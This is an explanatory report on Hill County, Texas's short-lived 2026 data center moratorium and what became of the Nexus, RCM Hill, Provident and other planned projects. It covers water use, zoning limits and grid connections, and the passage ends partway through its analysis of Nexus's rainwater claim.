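# The data center projects affected by Hill County, Texas's 2026 moratorium

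## The county, the vote and the 23 days of the moratorium

On May 12, 2026, the governing body of Hill County, a rural county in north-central Texas, voted 3-2 to halt construction of new data centers outside the county's cities for up to one year. Data centers are buildings that house the computers behind online services and artificial intelligence, and the largest in Texas draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Dozens of residents had come to the courthouse to ask for the halt. Shane Brassell, the elected head of the county's government, believed at least eight projects were coming to the county. The order appears to have been the first data center moratorium by any Texas county.

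The moratorium lasted 23 days. On June 4 the same five officials voted unanimously to rescind it, after a developer sued the county in federal court, so supporters did not get the year of study they had asked for. This report covers how those 23 days affected the projects then planned in the county, and what became of each project in the six months that followed, up to December 2026.

### Hill County and its government

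Hill County is roughly 55 miles south of Fort Worth, according to the Texas Tribune. Its commissioners meet in Hillsboro, the county seat. Bloomberg Law's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) described the county as an outer suburb of Dallas, though speakers at the May meeting talked about ranches, solar farms and volunteer fire departments.

Texas counties are governed by a commissioners court, which is similar to a council elsewhere and is not a court of law. It consists of four commissioners, each elected from one precinct, and the county judge (in Hill County, Brassell), who presides and votes. The court adopts the county's budget and maintains its roads, but has only narrow power to regulate what people build. In a proclamation on large industrial projects passed on June 4, the Hill County court cited its authority over roads, drainage, floodplains and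 the subdivision of land, according to *county rescinds data center moratorium* (2026), a report in the Lakelander, a local newspaper.

Zoning is missing from that list. Texas counties, unlike cities, generally cannot decide which uses are allowed on which land (Goldenstein, 2026). The county is the only general local government on unincorporated land, which lies outside city limits, so no local authority can forbid a landowner to build a data center there. In a letter written for RCM Hill, the company that later sued, Brassell had confirmed that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permit. The only permit he mentioned as necessary was for septic systems. RCM Hill quoted the letter in its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) and described the confirmation as critical to its judgment that the site was suitable.

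Developers are also not required to tell the county their plans. Brassell learned of projects from talk about farmers who had sold their land.

The county also has physical advantages, including its position near the Dallas-Fort Worth area and its easy access to natural gas pipelines and electricity (Lee, 2026, *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban*). The gas matters because many of the data centers planned there could have their own power plants, which would make them less dependent on the public grid. Land is cheap by a data center developer's standards. Lowell Williams, a third-generation rancher, said in KXXV's *Hill County among the first in Texas to enact a temporary ban* that someone had offered $56,000 an acre for the land across from his house. The county's appraisal district valued most of RCM Hill's site, a different tract, at $7,100 an acre. The two figures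 are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests why farmers were selling.

Developers are also turning to unincorporated land across the rest of the state. In *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county*, an article about Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, Martinez, Tauber and colleagues (2026) counted at least 248 planned data centers in Texas. Nearly half would stand on unincorporated land, compared with only 12 percent of existing ones. Robert Paterson, who teaches land use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, told Lee that the counties' weak powers are the reason for this shift. The need for large sites is probably another reason. RCM Hill's site covers more than 800 acres, and few cities have an empty tract that large inside their limits, so developers would look outside cities even if counties could zone.

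### The meeting of May 12

Jim Holcomb, the commissioner for Precinct 1, proposed the moratorium. The agenda described a temporary moratorium on "certain large-scale industrial energy storage, power generation ..." in the county's unincorporated areas. The Lakelander reported that residents filled the courtroom, lined the hallway and spoke for nearly four hours before the commissioners began to deliberate.

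Many speakers worried about water. Others spoke about damage to roads and about fire, since parts of the county have only volunteer fire departments. Much of the testimony was about the character of the place. One resident said that a solar farm had already reached one edge of their property and that a data center now threatened another. A man who lives 1,100 feet from a proposed site near Blum, a small town in the county, wondered whether he would still see the stars from his back porch. Some also worried about what the companies might leave behind. One speaker predicted that the centers would be obsolete in ten years, and another, Tim Lyness, wanted developers to pay for the clean-up in advance through a bond that the county would hold until they had done the work.

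Holcomb's main argument at the meeting was that builders were "coming faster than we can keep up with." Several had approached the county in recent weeks, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and he wanted time for studies. He called the question one of public health and safety and said he did not want to limit what people could do with their property.

The Texas Tribune described developers' representatives pleading with the commissioners to vote against the moratorium, and Lee quoted one of them by name. FOX 4's *North Texas county among first to attempt moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that nobody at the meeting spoke in favor of data centers, which cannot be right as stated but may be true of the residents. Holcomb said that many developers had also called him the night before, some as late as 10 p.m.

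The developers' representatives argued mainly that the projects would bring in money to help pay for schools and roads. Pervez Siddique, chief development officer of Prime Power, which builds power plants for data centers, warned of "a real hit" to the county's economy and tax base. How much a project adds to that base depends partly on its terms, since a Texas county can grant a tax abatement, which waives part of the property tax for some years.

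Siddique also answered the complaints about water and noise, saying that one planned data center would use as much water as five households and make as much noise as a home refrigerator. FOX 4 cited researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, who estimated that data centers could go from less than 1 percent of the state's water use in 2026 to as much as 9 percent in 2040, depending on the industry's growth and the fuel that powers the facilities. Both figures could be true, because Siddique was talking about one site, in which his company had an interest, while the researchers were projecting for the whole state. Neither figure measures what several large projects would do to Hill County's groundwater, which was one of the things Holcomb wanted to study.

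Property rights were the harder objection for the officials. Brassell said he had struggled to balance them against his concern for the county's future. State legislators had also raised property rights with him and reminded him that Governor Greg Abbott and President Donald Trump were pushing for data centers. The neighbors also had property at stake. Williams told KXXV that a data center so close to his ranch could ruin his plans for it.

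The court approved the moratorium 3-2. Holcomb and Larry Crumpton, of Precinct 2, voted for it, Scotty Hawkins, of Precinct 3, and Martin Lake, of Precinct 4, voted against it, and Brassell broke the tie. The court was less divided over data centers than over the moratorium. Brassell had told the room, "I do not want data centers in Hill County." Hawkins said he also wanted to stop them, but was voting no because he thought the moratorium was illegal, as the county attorney had just advised.

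Hill County's commissioners passed the moratorium partly to get the state government's attention. Hood County's commissioners had rejected a similar pause earlier in the year, after a state senator objected that counties had no power to impose one. Brassell expected lawsuits but went ahead. He told Lee that he had "no other mechanism but this," and that he hoped the legislature would take the matter up when its session opened in January 2027. Holcomb called the vote a plea for help. The Hill County commissioners also expressed support for hiring a county fire marshal, which they saw as one of the few tools they already had.

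### What the order covered

The order, formally titled the Hill County, Texas, Green Energy and Data Center Moratorium, halted new data centers of more than 1,000 square feet, new large-scale battery storage, power generation projects, and related infrastructure in the county's unincorporated areas. The 1,000-square-foot threshold is smaller than most American houses, so it would have exempted hardly any commercial data centers. The halt on power generation also affected data center developers, because a company that planned to run its computers on its own gas plant could not have started building the plant either. RCM Hill complained that the order did not restrict other kinds of industrial development.

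The moratorium was to last 12 months or until the commissioners adopted new infrastructure and public safety standards, whichever came first. During that time, officials were to study how such projects affect roads, drainage, groundwater and emergency response. Supporters also wanted to study electrical demand, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). The full 12 months would have ended in May 2027, about four months into the legislative session that Brassell was counting on.

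The Lakelander's account of the document gives these exemptions:

- existing projects, which took in data centers already under construction
- developments inside city limits
- agricultural operations

The order also had a waiver clause, under which the commissioners could let an individual project go ahead.

Two of the best-known projects seem to have been exempt from the start. Nexus was already building on a 2,000-acre site near Hubbard. Provident Data Centers, a Dallas developer, had proposed a 300-acre development in north Hillsboro that residents and local officials had been complaining about before the vote, according to The Texas Tribune. The county's order could not apply to the Provident site if it lay within Hillsboro's city limits.

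By May 12, RCM Hill had worked on its data center, Project Aquila, for more than 16 months. It had spent nearly $1 million and signed contracts to buy land from four owners. The project was "existing" in the ordinary sense, but RCM Hill had not broken ground, and it read the order as fully barring it from starting construction. On that reading, a developer was protected only if it had begun construction, however much it had already spent on land, studies and applications.

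### From May 12 to June 4

Brassell said he received the first threats of a lawsuit within 24 hours of the vote. At the commissioners' regular meeting on May 26, residents questioned whether the agenda gave enough detail about a planned closed session on litigation and asked the commissioners to postpone the session until the public knew more, according to the Lakelander's *court hears moratorium feedback in regular session* (2026). RCM Hill filed its suit on May 27, and the commissioners rescinded the moratorium at a special meeting on June 4. Holcomb and Crumpton, who had voted for it in May, both gave the county's exposure to liability as their reason for rescinding it.

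Twenty-three days is a short time in a data center project. RCM Hill had spent its 16 months of work on contracts, surveys and grid studies, and a developer at that stage doesn't lose construction time when a county bans construction for three weeks. The moratorium could still do damage if a developer missed a deadline set by someone else, such as the grid operator, if investors or future tenants lost confidence in the county, or if a company decided to build elsewhere.

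After the rescission, Brassell told Goldenstein that he still considered the moratorium a success, because some of the "less desirable" projects had "left the county" and because the county had gained time to learn about others. If he was right, those departures may be the order's most lasting effect. But Brassell has more reason than any other official to think well of the order, and Goldenstein's report does not name the projects. Developers do not have to disclose their plans to the county, so a project could be planned and abandoned without appearing in county records.

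## What the count of eight projects meant

The figure of eight began as Brassell's estimate of "at least eight," based on the talk about farmers selling land. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported the estimate on the day of the vote but cautioned that the actual number of proposals was unclear.

The better-known wording, "as many as eight," comes from Lee's May 15 article for E&E News, an energy and environment news service. Lee had interviewed Brassell the day before. Within three days, the figure had changed from a minimum, "at least eight," to a maximum. Brassell may have been more cautious with Lee, or the wording may have shifted in the writing. On May 19, K&L Gates' *People vs. Machines* (2026), a law firm's alert, said the moratorium could imperil as many as eight projects. That was probably too high even if the count was right, because Brassell certainly knew about Nexus, which was already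 under construction and therefore exempt.

Neither Brassell nor anyone else appears to have published a list of the eight.

### Why the count rose from two to eight

Brassell had given a much lower number at a commissioners' hearing on February 10. The hearing was about Nexus, which wanted a tax agreement with the county, and a resident asked about rumors of other data centers. Brassell answered that Nexus was the only active one he knew of, according to The Lakelander. The only other proposal was for the area around Abbott, a small town south of Hillsboro, and the county had not heard from that company since their first meeting.

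The Lakelander (2026) reported that by late April, residents who had been coming to meetings about solar and wind projects were also complaining about the number of data center proposals. Brassell said in May that he had understood the extent of the development only after the moratorium went on the agenda. Companies that opposed the moratorium began to call after they saw the agenda, according to The Lakelander.

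Some of the six additional projects may have been new, since Holcomb said several builders had approached the county in recent weeks. But at least two projects that Brassell left out of his answer already existed in February. According to the city's web page *Hillsboro Provident Data Center Project*, Provident's site in Hillsboro had been under contract since September 2024, and the company's president had presented the plan to the city council in open session in March 2025. RCM Hill had signed all four of its land contracts by the end of January 2026.

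Brassell may have left out Provident because he considered it a matter for the city. His omission of RCM Hill is harder to explain, because he signed the letter about zoning and permits that the company later relied on. However, the passage RCM Hill quoted from the letter does not mention a data center, and Brassell may have signed the letter after February.

The count therefore rose from two to eight partly because the county learned of projects it hadn't known about. Nexus had come to the commissioners with a request, but developers who needed nothing from them had little reason to call until the commissioners proposed to stop their projects.

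A count based on word of mouth can also be too high or too low. RCM Hill's single project involved four landowners, so a person who heard about four farmers selling could have counted four projects. Some developers also keep their plans secret, even from the officials they ask for help. When Hood County's commissioners considered supporting an unnamed business in July 2025, an economic development official told them that a nondisclosure agreement prevented her from answering their questions. The Texas Tribune (2026) later reported that the business was a data center.

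### What counts as a planned project

People call a data center "planned" at any stage from the first phone call to construction. The process usually starts when a developer or broker asks about land, water or taxes. An inquiry like this costs little and commits nobody to a project. Provident's project grew out of an April 2024 text message in which a real estate developer asked Hillsboro's city manager about 1,000 acres for housing. The company near Abbott had made an inquiry but, as far as Brassell knew in February, had gone no further.

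A more serious developer puts land under contract, which typically gives it the right to buy later, after it has studied the site. The farmer may therefore still own the land for a year or more. Brassell spoke of farmers who had "sold" their land, but RCM Hill had not yet paid most of the price for any of its four tracts.

The developer also needs a grid study, in which engineers work out whether the power lines can carry the new load. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, reviews the results. The study can begin before the developer has any land. RCM Hill sent its first questionnaire to a transmission company in January 2025, three months before it signed its first land contract. It later paid $183,000 in advance for the study.

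Even a request to connect to the grid is weak evidence that a data center will be built. By May 2026, requests to ERCOT from large projects totaled 439 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the grid had ever met. Data centers made up about 89 percent of those projects. Energy experts told The Texas Tribune that developers were unlikely to build them all.

Permits normally come later. Hill County requires no building permit, but a data center with its own power plant needs an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality and may need a groundwater district's approval for a well. Nexus told the commissioners in February that it had both.

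Construction is the last stage, and the public record can lag behind it. Developers register large buildings with the state, which reviews them for disabled access. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) for the first Nexus building lists a registration date of June 11, 2026, and a construction start date of January 6. A search of the registrations on May 12 would not have found that building, although work on the site had begun the previous November.

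### The named projects

Four developers' projects in the county have been publicly named. The table shows the stage each project had reached on the day of the vote.

| Developer | Site | Acres | Capacity | Stage on May 12, 2026 | Covered by the moratorium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus | Outside Hubbard | About 2,000 | 600 megawatts (reported target) | Construction | No, as an existing project |
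| RCM Hill (Project Aquila) | Unincorporated land near Hillsboro | More than 800 | 1,235 megawatts | Land under contract, grid studies approved | Yes |
| Abbott Land Holdings | Near county road HCR 3106 | 270 | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently, since it asked for a waiver |
| Provident | North Hillsboro, inside the city | About 300 | Unknown | Land under contract, site under study | No, as a project inside city limits |

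The capacities, in megawatts of electric power, are the most that each data center could draw. RCM Hill gave its own figure. The figure for Nexus is less firm because *Nexus DC Files Application for Dallas Data Center Project* (Oladimeji, 2026) described it as a target reported the previous December. If both figures are right, RCM Hill was planning for about twice as much power as Nexus on less than half the land. A count of projects doesn't show differences of this size. The one project that the moratorium clearly barred from starting was also the largest whose capacity is known.

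Abbott Land Holdings is the least certain entry. Its name became public because it asked the county to exempt its project from the moratorium, and the Lakelander described the project only as covering 270 acres. The project was probably a data center, but it could have been battery storage or a power plant, which the moratorium also covered. The company's name suggests that it made the inquiry near Abbott that Brassell mentioned in February, though the Lakelander did not connect the two.

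### Projects that are hard to count

Nexus plans four data center buildings and a power plant. It has registered each data center building separately, at an estimated $400 million each, so a count of registrations would show four projects at Hubbard. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation registered the second on June 25, and Zabalist's *Hill County, TX Construction Projects*, an index of the state's registrations, dates the third and fourth to November 17.

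Brassell almost certainly counted the Nexus buildings as one project. He spoke in February of "the Nexus project," and the buildings share an owner, an address and a planned power plant. Eight also makes no sense as a count of buildings, because Provident alone was considering as many as 12.

It is less clear whether Brassell counted Provident. The land belonged to Hillsboro's economic development corporation, so it would not have come up in talk about farmers selling out. But after the public complaints about the project, Brassell almost certainly knew about it by May. Baxtel's *Provident*, an entry in a directory of data centers, puts the tract inside Hillsboro's city limits. The city describes the land as zoned for heavy industry, which supports that location because counties have no general zoning power. If Brassell's eight included both Nexus and Provident, the moratorium could have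 stopped at most six of them.

CyrusOne, another data center company, is building a campus with a mailing address in Whitney, a town in Hill County. State records differ on which county the campus is in. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's November 2024 registration for the shell of the first building lists Bosque County, which borders Hill County to the west. The department's September 2025 registration for the interior lists Hill County at the same address.

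The CyrusOne campus is very probably in Bosque County. Baxtel's *CyrusOne* places it there, beside the Thad Hill Energy Center, a power plant whose name is unrelated to Hill County. The address also fits, since it lacks the HCR prefix used for the Hill County sites. The mistaken Hill County location also appears in Zabalist's index, which ranks CyrusOne among the property owners with the most valuable projects in that county. Even if the campus were in Hill County, the moratorium would have exempted its first building, which was already under construction.

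Hill County's count is also easy to confuse with Hood County's, because the Texas Tribune's May 12 article gave the figure "at least eight" for both. Hood's eight projects are much better documented. A 1999 state law gives that county special powers to protect its watershed, and its commissioners have used them to require developers to submit concept plans. The Texas Tribune reviewed plans for seven projects and counted an eighth that the city of Granbury had annexed. Together the eight would cover more than 7,600 acres.

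Comanche Circle, Fort Spunky, Project Red and Project Yellow are on Hood County's list, so they should not be used to fill gaps in Hill County's. An official list may also contain little detail. In Hood's records, only one of the seven plans included an estimate of how much power the data center would use.

### The projects without names

If Brassell's eight included all four projects in the table, four others remained unnamed in December 2026. The number unnamed would be five if he had left out Provident or if Abbott Land Holdings was not planning a data center, and six if both were true. It could be higher if "at least eight" was the more accurate wording.

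State building registrations do not reveal them. Zabalist's index lists 210 filings in Hill County, worth $2.23 billion in total. The four Nexus buildings make up $1.6 billion of that, and CyrusOne's misplaced interior work makes up another $275 million. The remaining $355 million or so covers everything else, including a Starbucks and a college soccer complex. That is too little to include another building as expensive as one of Nexus's, but it could include a small data center.

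Permits might reveal more as projects advance. In Hood County, residents began to suspect that a data center was coming when an energy company posted a sign on a fence about its application for a power plant's air permit. But in Hill County, Nexus is the only one of the four named developers known to have had an air permit or an approved well by the time of the vote. A project at the stage of an inquiry or a private land contract would not have needed either.

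Residents and developers at the May 12 meeting mentioned two other data centers that may be among the unnamed projects. One was proposed near Blum, in the northwest of the county, where none of the four named projects is known to be, so it may well have been a fifth project. The other, which Siddique of Prime Power spoke for, could also be an unnamed project, or one of the four under another company's name. Some of the unnamed projects may never become public, because they may be among those Brassell said had left the county.

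There is not enough evidence to count a later proposal among the eight. On November 18, 2026, KXXV's *New data center project being explored near Hillsboro* (2026) reported that an unnamed company was looking at a specific property outside Hillsboro's city limits. City officials stressed that this proposal was separate from Provident's, which had just collapsed (Belefanti, 2026, *Proposed Provident data center pulls out of Hillsboro deal*). The company could have been one of those that called Brassell in May, or it could have arrived after the moratorium ended.

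The proposal seems to have been at the inquiry stage, and Hill County's moratorium was no longer in force. However, Mariah Williams (2026), in *Killeen leaders work to craft data center zoning requirements*, reported on October 12 that a statewide moratorium had temporarily halted all new data center developments in Texas. If that halt was still in force in November, the company might have been able to choose its land but not to start building.

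## Projects inside city limits: Provident's site in Hillsboro

Provident's land was inside Hillsboro's city limits, so neither the moratorium nor its rescission on June 4 determined whether the project could proceed. Provident still gave up the site later in 2026.

Readers of the news in May could easily have assumed that the commissioners had stopped Provident's project. Construction Owners' *Texas county halts rural data center expansion for one year* correctly described the halt as covering unincorporated land, but it attributed the vote to residents' concern about several projects near Hillsboro and gave Provident's proposed 300-acre campus as an example.

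Provident was the obvious example because its site belonged to a public body, the Hillsboro Economic Development Corporation, which the city uses to attract employers. The corporation discussed the sale at public meetings, which farmers who sold to other developers did not hold. KXXV's *Residents attend Hill County data center meetings* reports that on Friday, April 24, residents went to meetings of both the commissioners court and the development corporation to talk about data centers. Some of the opposition that led to the county's moratorium was therefore about a project the county could not stop.

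Public ownership did not exempt the site. Only its location did, off US 81 and beside the city's industrial park.

The moratorium might have affected Provident if the company had expanded. Brian Glaser, the real estate developer who negotiated for Provident, also pursued neighboring private land, according to the City of Hillsboro. If any of that land was outside the city, Provident would have needed a waiver to build on it during the moratorium. However, there is no sign that the company ever had that land under contract.

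### What Provident needed instead

Provident Data Centers is a division of Provident Realty Advisors, a real estate company. It arranges land, power studies and engineering for the companies that will use its data centers, according to Baxtel. Its September 2024 contract with the development corporation suited that business because it gave Provident a long period to find out whether the site could get enough water and power. Provident could extend the contract by paying the corporation for each extra month.

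The corporation extended the contract by four months in spring 2026, according to Baxtel's *Concerns Grow Over Proposed 300-acre Land Sale for Data Center Project*. The city later said that the current term would end in November 2026 and could be extended again. If both statements refer to the same extension, the contract would otherwise have ended in July.

The land's heavy industrial zoning posed little obstacle to a data center. Belefanti (2026), in *Hillsboro Economic Development Corp. provides data center update*, reported on July 30 that Jessica Trew, the corporation's executive director, had said a data center could be built on such land without an agreement with the city. The zoning did not require a specific use permit, which the city can grant or refuse at its discretion.

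The city's account of the process sounds stricter. Once Provident had settled its design and the city had listed its concerns, the two would negotiate a development agreement, a binding contract that sets the terms of the project. The city said the project would not move forward without one.

Both accounts can be right. The zoning did not require a development agreement, but the city had other ways to insist on one, since its development corporation owned the land and the city supplied the water. Owning the land may have given the city less leverage than supplying the water, because the corporation had already contracted to sell. Unless the contract let the corporation back out, Provident might have been able to complete the purchase without a development agreement, though it would still have needed water from the city.

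Provident also planned to use a municipal management district to pay for the infrastructure. Such a district is a local government that can raise money for projects within a defined area. In a letter about a bill to create one elsewhere in Texas, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (2025) listed the powers to issue bonds and to impose assessments, fees and taxes. A district in Hillsboro could have borrowed to build water mains and repaid the debt from charges on the campus, so the city's other taxpayers would not have had to pay for them.

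On March 4, 2025, the city council voted unanimously to give conditional consent to the district. City Manager Megan Henderson told the council that this did not approve the data center and would only create a way to fund infrastructure if the city and the company later reached a deal. Because the landowner had to apply, Provident then sought the development corporation's approval, and the application went in that summer. The city expected the process to take 18 months, so if that period began with the application, the district would have been created in about early 2027.

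It is unclear whether anyone formally withdrew the MMD application. The city's timeline includes the words "no agreement is reached, the MMD application is withdrawn," but in a list of steps that Provident outlined in February 2025. The city was still negotiating when it published the list, so the word "if" is probably missing before "no agreement." The talks later failed, so a withdrawal is likely.

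### The water negotiation

When Glaser first contacted Henderson, in an April 2024 text about housing, she replied that there was probably not enough water for so large a development outside the city limits. She raised the same problem with Jay Hawes, Provident's president, in January 2025.

Provident's engineers gave the city their first estimates of the project's water use in the summer of 2025. A campus of up to 12 buildings would use about 350 million gallons a year if water cooled the computers, or 150 million if air did. Water cooling generally uses more because much of the water evaporates as it carries the heat away. The higher figure averages about 960,000 gallons a day. Henderson consulted the city's engineers and told Provident that this was an impossible amount for Hillsboro.

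The company's engineers answered that data center designs vary enormously in how much water they use, and that they would set the project's water use according to what the city could supply. They suggested in a call on July 14 that a "middle tier" of up to 175 million gallons a year might be feasible. On August 27, engineers for both sides ruled out water cooling and raised the upper estimate for air cooling from 150 million gallons to 175 million.

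The new limit was half of Provident's highest figure, but a sixth more than its first estimate for air cooling. It comes to about 480,000 gallons a day for the full campus, or 40,000 for each of the 12 buildings if they all used the same amount. Provident would have added the buildings one or two at a time, so the city might have been able to supply the first few but not the last. The engineers also noted that an air-cooled campus would send no cooling water into the sewers.

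An annual total is a poor guide to water demand on the hottest days, when a data center needs the most cooling and residents are also likely to use the most water. The city needed to know whether its pipes could meet that peak and still deliver enough water to fight a fire. At the August meeting, the participants asked Walker Partners, the city's engineers, for a technical memo on the options.

Work on the memo did not start for almost ten months. Henderson asked Walker Partners for a proposal in October and forwarded it to Provident's engineers on November 11. They approved it on June 10, 2026, and the city told Walker Partners to go ahead a week later. The memo was to cover:

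- average and peak daily demand
- sources of water other than the city's drinking supply
- the infrastructure needed for the first one or two buildings, and for each later stage

Provident's approval came six days after the commissioners rescinded the moratorium, but the company was probably not waiting for the county. It had held the proposal for seven months, and the moratorium was in force for only 23 days of that time. Provident also had a reason to hurry, because it was paying for extensions to a contract that would end in November.

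### Residents' objections and the city's replies

Water was also one of the residents' main concerns. On April 16, 2026, a group called Go Hillsboro held a public forum on data centers with speakers from the governor's economic development office, ERCOT and an engineering firm. Patricia Jackson, one of the dozens of people who attended, said Hillsboro tended "to have the water flow a little low," according to KXXV's *Local residents turn out for Hillsboro Data Center Summit*. The city says the forum was not about any specific proposal and none of the speakers had an active project in the county.

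Many residents who spoke about the proposed sale on April 24 opposed it. Construction Owners' *Hillsboro residents push back as Texas data center land deal advances* lists their concerns as energy use, water demand and the long-term effects on the community. Residents also raised traffic and noise. Four days later the city held its own forum, with an overview of the project followed by questions and comments from the public. The Hillsboro Chamber of Commerce's notice for the event, *Community Forum*, said officials would make no decisions there.

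By the summer, the city was promising that officials and members of the development corporation would visit working data centers while staff compiled a list of concerns for Provident to answer. Provident's representatives were to come to Hillsboro "at some point" to discuss them.

The city also published a comparison of a typical large factory and a typical hyperscale data center, the very large kind that the biggest technology companies use.

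| | Data center | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Property value | $3 billion | $490 million |
| Property tax at full value | $24 million | $3 million |
| Permanent jobs | 50–80 | 350–500 |
| Payroll | $5 million | $22 million |
| Water use per year | 200 million gallons | 80 million gallons |
| Noise | 50–90 decibels | 80–100 decibels |

The city cautioned that these figures were not for Provident's project. They also somewhat overstate the tax advantage of a data center, because the tax shown is 0.8 percent of the data center's value but only about 0.6 percent of the factory's. If both were taxed at 0.8 percent, the factory would pay almost $4 million, and the data center would bring in about six times as much tax instead of eight. Any tax abatement would reduce the advantage further.

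The comparison supports the residents on water, since the typical data center uses two and a half times as much as the factory. Even Provident's reduced limit of 175 million gallons was more than twice the factory's use. The data center would also employ far fewer people.

No factory was competing with Provident for the site. From 2022 to 2024, the development corporation and a group of neighboring landowners had tried to sell the area for warehouses and distribution. They worked with one prospective buyer for about a year before the deal collapsed. If the corporation had turned Provident away, the land might have stayed empty for some time.

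### How the deal ended

At the end of July 2026, the city was still considering tighter rules. It had said in June that it would evaluate a separate zoning class for data centers, and Belefanti's July report described a possible requirement for a specific use permit. That requirement would let the city refuse a data center even on land zoned for heavy industry.

Belefanti reported on November 17 that Provident had pulled out, and that the city had announced in August that the company no longer had the property under contract. Provident never completed the purchase. It may have cancelled the contract, as buyers often can while they are still studying a site, or it may have stopped paying for extensions. The two sides may have kept talking without a contract after August, or the news may just have been slow to spread.

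Neither Provident nor the city appears to have explained the decision publicly. Water is a plausible reason because it had been the main difficulty for two years. Walker Partners could have finished the memo by August and found that the city could not supply the campus, or that doing so would cost too much. But the city does not seem to have published the memo, and the contract may have ended before the engineers finished it.

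Another possible reason for Provident's decision is uncertainty about connecting to the grid. *Texas Gov. Abbott Directs Data Center Audit* (Thornton and Warner, 2026) reports that on August 3 Governor Abbott ordered an audit of the data center projects seeking to connect to the ERCOT grid, and that ERCOT paused its connection process in response. A company paying monthly to keep a site would have had good reason to stop if it no longer knew when it could get power. The timing fits, but there is no direct evidence that the pause affected Provident's decision, and the contract could have ended in the first days of August or earlier.

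Local opposition may have contributed to Provident's departure. Provident Realty Advisors had abandoned a proposed $1.3 billion data center in Chesterton, Indiana, after a backlash from residents, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Application for $1.3bn data center in Chesterton, Indiana, withdrawn*. But in Hillsboro the company kept its contract through the protests of April and May and then approved the water study, so if opposition drove it away, it did so slowly or together with something else.

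The county's moratorium is the least likely explanation, because it never applied to the site and had ended before Provident went ahead with the water study. Provident also cannot have been one of the "less desirable" projects that Brassell said in early June had already left the county, because it still had its contract then.

The development corporation kept the land after Provident left. The city does not appear to have adopted the new zoning class or the permit requirement by December 2026. Unless it does, another developer could buy the site and build a data center there without a specific use permit, although it would face the same water shortage. City zoning would not apply to the separate project KXXV reported in November, because the property that company was considering is outside the city limits.

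## Projects already under construction: the Nexus campus near Hubbard

The Nexus campus near Hubbard, in the southeast of the county, was exempt from the moratorium because Nexus had already started work there. It is on unincorporated land, so city limits did not protect it as they did Provident's site.

How much of the campus was exempt depends on the order's wording, which the published accounts only paraphrase. The Lakelander said the order exempted "existing projects" and would not affect data centers already under construction. FOX 4 described the exempt projects as those "currently under construction." The law firm K&L Gates concluded that the moratorium covered early-stage projects "not yet under active construction." RCM Hill attached the order to its complaint as an exhibit, but the complaint does not quote the exemption.

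None of these versions settles whether clearing land counts as construction, whether several buildings on one site are one project, or whether an exempt data center's power plant is also exempt. These questions mattered little to developers who had built nothing, but they mattered to Nexus because it planned four data center buildings and a power plant and had not started all of them by May 12.

### The campus

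Nexus Data Centers is based in The Woodlands, north of Houston. In December 2025 it announced an investment by a private equity firm and said construction had already begun on its first campus, in Hubbard (Nexus Data Centers' *Nexus Partners With Transition Equity Partners*). The site is between Highway 171 and County Road 3369.

Most reports put the campus at about 2,000 acres, but Brassell said Nexus first told the county it had bought 400 acres and later said about 3,000, according to KXXV's *Nexus Data Center withdraws tax break agreement*. The highest figure may include land Nexus owns beyond the campus it has announced.

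The buildings will take up little of this land. In February 2026 the company described four buildings of 400,000 square feet each. The state registrations list 491,378 square feet each, almost a quarter more. At that size, four single-story buildings would cover about 45 acres, or a little over 2 percent of a 2,000-acre site. That leaves room for the power plant, ponds and possibly more buildings.

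The power plant will burn natural gas and supply the campus directly. This arrangement is called "behind the meter" because the electricity does not pass through the public grid. Nexus says the campus therefore will not rely on the grid. The arrangement would also have made Nexus less dependent than RCM Hill on ERCOT's studies and deadlines, which may be one reason its project was further along. But the buildings cannot run until the plant does, unless Nexus also arranges a grid connection.

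The capacity of the campus is uncertain. Data Center Map's *Nexus Hubbard Campus* gives 600 megawatts, the same target Oladimeji mentioned. Cleanview, a service that tracks planned projects, lists an "expansion" of 7,200 megawatts on the same 2,000 acres. That would be about 8 percent of the highest demand the Texas grid has met. Cleanview gives no source for the figure, and neither Nexus's December announcement nor the state registrations support it.

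Cleanview's other entries for Hubbard are also hard to reconcile with the 600-megawatt plan. It lists 500 megawatts for the first phase and 400 megawatts each for Building 2 and Building 4. It also expects the first phase to open in 2026, although Nexus told the state it would not finish Building 1 until October 2027. The 600-megawatt target is therefore better supported.

### Air permits and noise

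Nexus said in February that the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality had issued permits for the power plant. A representative told residents that federal rules would closely regulate its emissions.

Data Center Map's entry leaves some doubt about whether Nexus already had an air permit, because it mentions only applications to build the gas turbines and backup diesel generators. But the entry may be out of date, since it still lists the whole campus as "planned." Large power plants also often need more than one air permit, so Nexus could have had one while waiting for another.

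A company generally needs an air permit before it starts building a large gas plant. If Nexus was still waiting for that permit on May 12, it probably had not started building the plant, and the county could have argued that the plant was not an existing project under the moratorium.

Nexus said it had surveyed existing sound levels and would design the campus to stay at or below 65 decibels, about as loud as a normal conversation. The report of the hearing does not specify where Nexus would measure this, which matters because a house a mile away would be much quieter if the limit applied at the edge of the site than if it applied at the house. A data center also runs all night, when the countryside is usually far quieter than a conversation. Linda Pauley, a resident who spoke to the commissioners in April, worried about people living as far as two miles away.

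### The claim of 2 billion gallons of rain

Nexus plans to rely mainly on rainwater collected in retention ponds. It would also use up to 100,000 gallons a day of treated wastewater from Hubbard, and the Prairielands Groundwater Conservation District has approved a backup well.

At a town hall in Hubbard in November 2025, Jerry Schafer, Nexus's director of regulatory affairs and community outreach, said studies showed that the site would capture 2 billion gallons of rain a year. An inch of rain on 2,000 acres is about 54 million gallons, so Nexus would have to capture almost 37 inches a year. That is roughly the average annual rainfall in this part of Texas, so the company would need to keep nearly all of it.

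No site can capture all the rain that falls on it. Soil and plants take up much of the rain on open land, and ponds lose water to evaporation, although Nexus says it will use engineered methods to limit this. Roofs collect rain much better, but 45 acres of them would yield only about 45 million gallons a year. Even with 3,000 acres to collect from, Nexus would have to capture about two-thirds of the rain to reach 2 billion gallons. That figure is probably an estimate of all the rain that falls on the site, which either Schafer or the newspaper described as the amount captured.

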